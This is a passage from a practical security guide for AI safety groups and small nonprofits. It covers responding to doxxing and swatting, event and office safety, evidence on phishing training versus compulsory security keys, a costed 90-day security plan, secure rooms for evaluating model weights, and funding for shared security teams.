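A doxxing plan fits on one page, and the time to write it is before anyone needs it. It should name a friend who can take over the target's accounts and messages, a place to stay for a few nights, and the number of the local police station. On the day, the order matters:

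1. **Decide whether anyone is in danger.** If the post comes with a specific threat, or a stranger is outside, leave or call the emergency number. The other steps can wait.
2. **Save the evidence before reporting it.** Take screenshots that show the web address and the time, and save the page. After that, ask the site to remove it.
3. **Warn the people at home**, and anyone else whose details are in the post.
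4. **Call the police about swatting**, which means faking an emergency so that armed officers raid someone's home. Ask them to put a note on the address and to phone before sending a team. Marwick and colleagues recommend this wherever police carry guns, though they acknowledge that calling the police can itself be risky or frightening for people from groups that suffer police discrimination.
5. **Turn off notifications and hand over the phone.** The friend reads the messages, saves the threats and passes on only what needs a decision. For some people 72 hours of this is enough, while others need weeks.
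6. **Tell the employer**, which may receive calls and emails too.

Targets of harassment shouldn't argue with their harassers, since direct replies rarely stop the harassment. If someone threatens to reveal a secret unless the target pays or stays silent, the advice is to stop all contact, save the messages and tell someone trustworthy. Paying usually leads to another demand. Blackmail depends on the victim feeling too ashamed to tell anyone, so telling even one friend weakens it.

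### Offices and events

AI safety people often meet in group houses, rented rooms and small shared offices with no guard at the door. A reading group of eight doesn't need one. For a public event, or any event with a well-known speaker, a few cheap measures cover most problems:

- Show the neighbourhood on the public page and send the exact address to people who have registered. This is most important when the venue is someone's home.
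- Keep the guest list private, and ask before taking photographs or recording. Speakers can refuse to let the host post a recording or use their picture.
- Put one person at the door with the list and a phone. Decide beforehand who asks a disruptive guest to leave and who calls the police.
- Know the second way out, and make sure nobody has locked it.

Protesters outside an event are usually exercising a right. The organisers should keep the entrance clear, leave the protesters alone and carry on. They should respond differently to anyone who pushes their way in, follows someone to their car or has sent threats before.

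Offices need a locked door, a sign-in sheet for visitors and a rule that nobody holds the door open for a stranger. Staff can take off badges and company T-shirts before going out, as OpenAI told its employees to do. A small organisation has little reason to publish its floor and suite number on its website. Anyone who answers the phone should know not to say whether a colleague is in, even when trying to be helpful.

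### Who looks after the person targeted

Marwick and colleagues observe that researchers can follow every piece of advice and still be harmed. They conclude that institutions should be responsible for protecting researchers, and that employers who leave it to individuals tend to blame them afterwards. They rely mostly on experience and published case studies of academics, and don't measure how much institutional support helps. But their argument fits what happened to Encode and The Midas Project. Better personal habits couldn't have prevented the knock on Calvin's door, but a lawyer could object to the subpoena for him.

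A small organisation can take on this responsibility fairly simply. One named person receives every report of a threat, legal demand or wave of abuse, at any hour, and a deputy covers holidays. The named person keeps a dated log, because five odd messages to five employees may come from one sender, and nobody will notice if each employee deletes their own. They can also spend up to a fixed sum, perhaps $2,000, on a hotel, a locksmith or an hour with a lawyer without asking for approval.

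The person targeted needs practical help more than praise. The organisation can pay for the data-removal service and a therapist, move deadlines, and take over media enquiries. It should ask before making a public statement in their support, since some people want one and others want the attention to fade. It should not distance itself from them. Marwick and colleagues found that institutions that do this can appear to endorse the abuse, which may then get worse.

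Junior people need the most attention, because they have the least money and the most to lose from damaging search results about them. A lead researcher can take the media calls for a controversial paper and let students choose whether to put their names on it. Independent researchers and bloggers have no employer to do any of this, but two or three of them can agree to be each other's contacts, swap the one-page plans and keep spare keys to each other's flats.

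## Getting a group to adopt security practices

Most of the defences described so far are cheap and well known, but groups rarely adopt them just because their members have heard of them. The best evidence favours requiring a few measures and helping people set them up. There is much less evidence that training people to be careful works.

### Why known defences go unused

*DuoLungo* (2026), a small study of a university's compulsory login check, found that 77 percent of the 57 participants thought the check made their accounts safer. But 70 percent said it hadn't motivated them to turn on a similar check anywhere else. Two thirds already used one elsewhere, so some may have had little left to turn on. Still, people seem to accept these checks when they're required more readily than they turn them on by choice.

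People put off security practices partly because the person who does the work gets only part of the benefit. When a policy analyst spends an hour registering a security key, it mostly protects colleagues and the officials named in the analyst's notes, and the analyst loses nothing by putting it off until next week.

Small teams also have nobody whose job is to make sure people follow security practices. LessWrong's team often chooses speed over security, and is probably typical. Hiring outsiders doesn't always help. Jarrah, a security practitioner who comments on the EA Forum, described a company with altruistic goals that hired contractors to protect its mission. The contractors wrote the kind of policies that reassure customers, and staff were told not to be the reason the company lost a sale, even though sales had nothing to do with why it wanted security.

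Many researchers also dislike secrecy on principle. Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs* quotes the physicist Edward Teller's account of asking Niels Bohr to keep fission research secret from the Nazis. Bohr replied that secrecy must never enter physics. Someone who agrees with Bohr may see any security rule as the first step towards a ban on publishing, and resist it. Starting with security keys, software updates and the removal of old accounts helps, because these measures don't restrict publishing.

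Finally, warnings can sound paranoid, especially when they come with a long list of powerful enemies and no instructions. People who believe such a warning may conclude that they can't do anything about the threat, and those who don't believe it will pay less attention to the next one.

### A trial of phishing training on 19,789 employees

The usual response to phishing is to train staff to recognise it. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) tested this at UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system. The hospital randomly divided its staff into five groups of about 3,950 and sent them a simulated phishing email in each of eight months between January and October 2023. People in the control group who clicked the link saw an ordinary error page. Those who clicked in the other four groups saw a training page, which was either static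 or interactive and gave either general advice or advice about the email they had just fallen for.

Training lowered the average failure rate by 1.7 percentage points and reduced the odds that a given person would click by 9.5 percent. The choice of email had a much larger effect. A message about the recipient's Outlook password drew clicks from 1.8 percent of recipients, while one about a change to the vacation policy drew clicks from 30.8 percent. Over the eight months, 56 percent of employees clicked at least once.

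The hospital's mandatory annual security course made no detectable difference either. Employees who had finished it within the past month clicked about as often as those who were overdue to retake it.

Part of the explanation is that few people read the training. Over half of the sessions lasted ten seconds or less, and staff completed only 24 percent of them. People who finished an interactive session had 19 percent lower odds of clicking later than those who had the same kind of training but didn't finish. They may have been more careful people to begin with, but Ho and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the difference, because people who finished a static page showed no such improvement.

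The trial counted clicks, which are much less serious than giving away a password. It also tested only training pages shown after a mistake, so we can't tell from it whether an hour with a good teacher would help a small team. But other large studies have also been discouraging. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that this kind of training could make people more likely to fall for phishing. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain and others, 2024) found that it could leave employees overconfident. According to Ho and colleagues, the training in the 2024 study helped slightly, but no more than an email that warned of consequences for failing the next test.

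Lain and colleagues had better results when they asked staff to report suspicious emails. The reports revealed new campaigns quickly, the extra work was manageable, and employees kept reporting throughout. A small group could therefore skip the annual video and spend the time making sure everyone knows where to forward a suspicious email.

### What happened when organisations made login checks compulsory

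One university began offering its students and staff a second login check in 2019, according to *Lessons Learnt from a 2FA roll out within a higher education organisation* (2020). It relied on persuasion at first, then made the check compulsory when sign-ups slowed. By July 2020, almost all of its 19,500 users had it. The pandemic had sent everyone home by then, which may have made the rule easier to justify. The university also gave hardware tokens to a few people who couldn't use the standard app, such as those without a smartphone.

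Requiring security keys seems to prevent phishing as well as increase enrolment. Google began requiring them in early 2017 and had no reported or confirmed takeovers of work accounts among its more than 85,000 employees as of July 2018, according to Krebs on Security (2018). The count is Google's own, and there was no comparison group.

A real attack on the internet company Cloudflare comes closer to a test. In July 2022, at least 76 employees received text messages that linked to a fake login page, according to Cloudflare's *The mechanics of a sophisticated phishing scam and how we stopped it* (2022). Three of them entered their passwords. The attacker tried those passwords on the real site but couldn't get in, because Cloudflare required a security key for every application, so employees had no login code to give away. A very similar attack succeeded at another company, Twilio, at around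 the same time.

A default can achieve some of what an order would when nobody has the authority to issue one. By the end of 2021, Google had automatically turned on two-step verification for 150 million accounts and reported that this halved account thefts, a figure that *Simple But Not Secure* (2024) repeats.

Getting the last few people to comply takes a long time in a large organisation. At Microsoft, phishing-resistant logins covered 92 percent of staff accounts in April 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Reports 92% Adoption Rate for Phishing-Resistant MFA Among Corporate Users*. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) reported coverage of 99.6 percent of employees and devices that November, and *Securing our future* (2026) reported 99.97 percent of user and device pairs in July 2026. A ten-person nonprofit can probably finish in a few weeks, provided the director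 isn't exempted.

### Why the last few people matter most

Suppose a phishing campaign reaches all 20 people in an organisation, and each has a 5 percent chance of falling for it. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that nobody falls for it is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent, so the chance that at least one person does is about 64 percent.

| People without protection | Chance that at least one is caught |
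|---|---|
| 20 | 64% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 0 | 0% |

Protecting half the staff still leaves a 40 percent chance of a break-in. The first person to get a key lowers the organisation's risk by only about two percentage points, while the last person lowers it by five. Early volunteers therefore see little benefit from their effort, which is a good argument for requiring everyone to use a key. Training does little by comparison. If it cut each person's risk by the 9.5 percent in the hospital trial, the chance that at least one of the 20 is caught would fall from 64 percent to about 60 percent.

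The table depends on several assumptions:

- **Keys stop every attack.** If they stop only nine in ten, as the earlier examples assumed, then protecting 18 people leaves a risk of about 18 percent instead of 10.
- **People fail independently.** A fake email that fools one colleague may fool others for the same reason. That would make the mistakes cluster, so the chance of at least one would be lower than the table shows. But an attacker who has taken over one account can use it to write to the others, which raises their risk.
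- **Everyone has the same 5 percent risk.** The two people without keys may be the busiest or most senior, whom attackers most want to reach.
- **There is only one campaign.** Over four similar campaigns, two unprotected people would face a combined risk of about 34 percent.

The calculation also treats all break-ins as equally bad. A group that can't protect everyone in the first week should start with the people who manage its accounts, because an attacker who broke into one of their accounts could do the most damage.

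### What EFF learned from advising 66 groups

The digital rights group EFF (2025) estimates that it advised 66 groups on operational security that year, in sessions with at least 2,000 participants. Many worked on issues such as abortion access, transgender rights and climate justice. They usually couldn't afford consultants, and EFF says ordinary security firms are designed to protect corporate infrastructure anyway.

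In June 2026 EFF described how it runs these sessions. It starts by learning about the group's work and the attacks its peers have faced, then builds a threat model with the members. Sometimes this is all a group needs. With permission, EFF may also search public records, data brokers and leaked databases for information about the group. Training comes last and covers only the threats the group has identified.

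EFF found it easiest to begin with changes that need no technology. A group that already assigns roles for its events can make one person responsible for backups, agree on code words, and decide what to do if it loses access to a service. EFF also warns that a threat model without a plan of action can lead to "privacy nihilism", the feeling that protection is hopeless. Its trainers try to recommend tools that people will use, even if more secure ones exist.

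EFF is drawing on practitioners' experience and doesn't report how many groups kept up their new habits. Its clients worry more about the police and harassers than about foreign spies, but an AI safety group faces much the same problem of persuading busy, underpaid people to change how they work. Small groups can move quickly once they decide to. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, writes that some of the most significant progress in newsroom security over the past decade came from smaller, newer outlets.

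### A 90-day plan for a ten-person nonprofit

The costs below are rough estimates for a nonprofit that already owns reasonably new laptops and pays for a business version of Google's or Microsoft's email.

| Days | Step | Money | Owner's hours | Hours per colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | Appoint an owner; list every account | $300 | 16 | 1 |
| 21–45 | Make security keys compulsory | $660 | 12 | 1.5 |
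| 46–70 | Manage the laptops | $1,000 a year | 16 | 1 |
| 71–80 | Write and test an offboarding checklist | $0 | 6 | 0 |
| 81–90 | Run an incident drill | $0 | 6 | 1.5 |
| **Total** | | **$1,960** | **56** | **5** |

With nine colleagues, the plan takes about 100 hours of staff time, or about 13 working days. At $50 an hour, the full cost is about $7,000. Afterwards the owner spends perhaps three hours a month on it. In the invented examples above, a key alone saved the policy analyst 27 days a year.

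**The owner** should be someone inside the organisation who understands its work, even if they aren't a security expert. They need half a day a week, a deputy, and the director's written backing to lock out anyone who misses a deadline, including the director. The $300 pays for a short outside review of the plan. Impact Shield's *IT Security to Protect Your Impact*, for example, offers high-impact nonprofits anything from a two-hour review to several months of work.

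The account inventory is a spreadsheet with a row for each service, showing who administers it, how people log in, what data it holds and which other services it can reach. Card statements and the password manager will turn up forgotten subscriptions. The owner then closes accounts nobody needs and makes sure each important service has two administrators, so that one person's illness doesn't lock everyone out.

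**Security keys.** The $660 buys two keys for each person and two spares. It is best to announce a deadline three weeks ahead and register all the keys in one meeting, with the owner there to help. Most problems, such as an old mail program that can't use a key, appear in that meeting. On the deadline, the owner turns off login by text message and other codes for everyone. Groups that log in through Microsoft will have to do some of this anyway. According to Forrester's *Microsoft Makes Passkeys Default* (2026), Microsoft started switching users from text and voice codes to passkeys in September 2026 and will retire its own text and voice codes by 1 February 2027.

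Management software lets the owner check that each laptop is encrypted and up to date, and wipe it if it's lost. Staff reasonably want to know what else the owner can see, so the owner should show them the software's screen. EFF found that small organisations often depend on personal devices they don't control. If the nonprofit can't afford to replace personal laptops, it can keep restricted files off them. It's better to leave personal phones unmanaged and require only an up-to-date operating system for work email.

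**Offboarding** means removing a person's access on the day they leave. The checklist covers their main account and open sessions, shared passwords, access keys for models and cloud services, chat groups, and any documents that only they own. It also applies to volunteers and contractors. The checklist's owner can test it by checking whether the last three people who left still have access to anything, and will often find that at least one does.

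For the incident drill, one person pretends to have typed their password into a fake page, and the others respond. Cloudflare's response is a useful model. Staff began reporting the phishing messages within about a minute, and the security team warned everyone nine minutes after the attack began and had reset the stolen passwords within 48 minutes. Cloudflare has a security team on duty day and night, so completing the same steps within an hour during the working day would be a good result for a nonprofit. The first drill will probably show that nobody knows how to end a colleague's logged-in sessions.

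### Measuring whether the plan works

Completed training courses are a poor measure, as the hospital trial showed. Click rates on simulated phishing are also misleading, because a manager can improve them just by sending a less tempting email. The owner can check these five figures each month or after each drill:

- the share of people whose main account accepts only a key or passkey (the target is 100 percent)
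- the share of laptops that installed the latest security update within two weeks
- the time between a person's departure and the end of their access
- the time from the first mistake in a drill to the first report
- the number of suspicious messages that staff report

The number of reports should rise at first. More than 90 percent of the reports that Cloudflare's security team receives turn out to be harmless, and the company still encourages them. It also didn't reprimand the three employees who gave away their passwords, because people who fear punishment hide their mistakes. If a ten-person group receives no reports for three months, the owner should ask why.

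### Secure rooms and locked-down laptops

Groups that handle model weights need more than this plan. *Take SCIFs, it's dangerous to go alone* (Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish, 2024) proposes that AI labs borrow practices from fields such as nuclear energy and construction. It opens with two leaks. In January 2024, a model from the French company Mistral leaked, reportedly through an employee of another company that Mistral had shared it with. Earlier, Meta's LLaMA had appeared on the message board 4chan a week after Meta announced it.

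A lab could respond by limiting outside evaluators to sending a model questions and reading its answers. Volkov and colleagues argue that this is too restrictive for a good audit, because researchers who study a model's inner workings need the weights. They suggest two ways to give evaluators access to the weights without letting the weights get out.

The first is a SCIF, the American government's term for a secure room where people handle secret material. Evaluators hand over their phones at the door and can work freely inside, but can't take anything out. Guards protect the room, and staff regularly inspect it for hidden devices. The second is a laptop that only connects to the lab's research system. It has no USB or display ports and almost no software. An evaluator could still copy text from the screen by hand, but couldn't copy hundreds of gigabytes of weights that way.

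The post suggests that universities and AI hubs could share such rooms, which might give academics access they don't have now. It leaves the cost for later work, and raises but doesn't answer the question of whether a SCIF would cut an evaluator's productivity by 20 percent, or by a factor of two or ten. An evaluation that normally takes three weeks would take just under four weeks, six weeks or thirty weeks, respectively. Just under four weeks might be acceptable in exchange for access to the weights, but thirty weeks would make the evaluation pointless if the company plans to release the model next month.

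Jarrah's experience suggests using such rooms sparingly. Experts on industrial control systems told Jarrah that cutting a network off from the internet tends to fail because people who need to move data bring in USB drives. Jarrah thinks AI research needs too much outside data for this isolation to be practical. The objection is strong for a whole research team, but weaker for an evaluator who spends a few weeks in a room with one model. For most evaluations, a locked-down laptop seems the better first step, since a lab can lend one without building a room.

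An even more ambitious project, the SL5 Task Force, has about 40 members from across the industry. According to the talk *Security* (2025), it wants American labs to be able to protect their models at the highest of RAND's security levels within three years. A nonprofit that never holds model weights does not need this level of protection.

### Conditions from funders and labs

Funders and labs could require good security practices from many organisations at once. A funder could require security keys and an offboarding checklist before it pays a grant. A lab could require the same before it shares an unreleased model. Some evaluators might welcome a clear standard in place of long negotiations over access.

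The risk is that they will require whatever is easiest to document. Ho and colleagues note that organisations often run security training to satisfy regulators and insurers, and their trial shows that such training can achieve little. A condition should therefore specify a few settings that somebody can check in ten minutes, and a funder that imposes it should add the $7,000 to the grant. Otherwise a group of three will spend a month writing policies that nobody reads, while a large organisation will pass easily.

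Some large funders offer help instead. The Ford Foundation's *Keeping those on the front lines of change safe* describes a free assessment tool and a series of webinars for grantees. The Packard Foundation gave $500,000 for a safety and security programme for its American grantees. Open Philanthropy's *Wavefront Security Cybersecurity Services* records a grant of $206,464 for subsidised security work at nonprofits in AI safety and related fields. That amount would pay for the 90-day plan, including staff time, at about 29 ten-person groups.

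More money is available for inventing defences. The Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* offers $4.5 million to $5.5 million a year for projects on security technology for AI. Some of that technology may eventually help small groups, but they will still need to do routine tasks such as removing former volunteers' logins.

### Sharing a security team

A ten-person nonprofit can't employ its own security specialist, but thirty of them could share one. Wavefront Security, founded in 2023, sells its services to nonprofits at cost, and its customers include organisations that test AI models for safety. Nonprofits also exchange information about attacks through an organisation called NGO-ISAC, according to ArmorText's *The Lock & Key Lounge*. A think tank contacted by TA419 could use it to warn others within a day.

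Specialists are still scarce. Abbey Chaver of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) estimated that about 120 people had done significant work on securing AI infrastructure against the gravest risks, equivalent to 40 to 60 working full time. They mostly protect models and computing hardware, so they are unlikely to prioritise a think tank's email. The Internet Society's *The Organizations on the Front Lines of a Safer Internet* (2026) warns that the nonprofits and volunteers who protect high-risk groups online need help themselves. AI may partly make up for the shortage. In 2026, OpenAI's *Daybreak for frontline defenders* announced $1 billion in subsidised access to its security tools for organisations with few resources, including nonprofits, starting in the United States.

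A shared provider is also an attractive target, because anyone who breaks into it might reach all its clients. Clients should give it access only while it is working for them, require it to use security keys, and keep an administrator account of their own. They should also ask whether it keeps its client list confidential, as Impact Shield does.

### When security costs too much

A login procedure that takes each person ten extra minutes a day adds up to about 370 hours a year for a ten-person group, more than three times the hours needed for the whole 90-day plan. Tapping a security key once a day on a trusted laptop takes much less time than logging in again every hour.

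Strict vetting can keep out the people a field needs. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* notes that a standard US government background check can take months or even years. Well over half of the people who worked full time at AI safety organisations in 2025 hadn't done so three years earlier. Checks that long would have turned many of them away, especially students and foreign citizens. A small group can let newcomers start on open and internal work the day they join, then give them access to restricted files one at a time when a task requires it.

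Suspicion between colleagues may be the most lasting harm that security practices cause, though it is the hardest to measure. A spy in a ten-person group could do real harm, but so could a rumour of one, because colleagues would stop sharing half-finished ideas. Applying the same rules to everyone avoids singling anyone out. For example, the director and the intern both hand over their phones at the door, and both lose access to the restricted folder when their part of the project ends. Anyone with a specific concern about a colleague should take it privately to the person responsible for security. The concern should be based on conduct, such as copying files the night before resigning, and not on nationality, accent or an awkward manner.

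The owner can limit all three drawbacks by giving each new rule an expiry date. After six months the rule lapses unless the owner can name the threat it addresses and the staff can say how much time it takes to follow.
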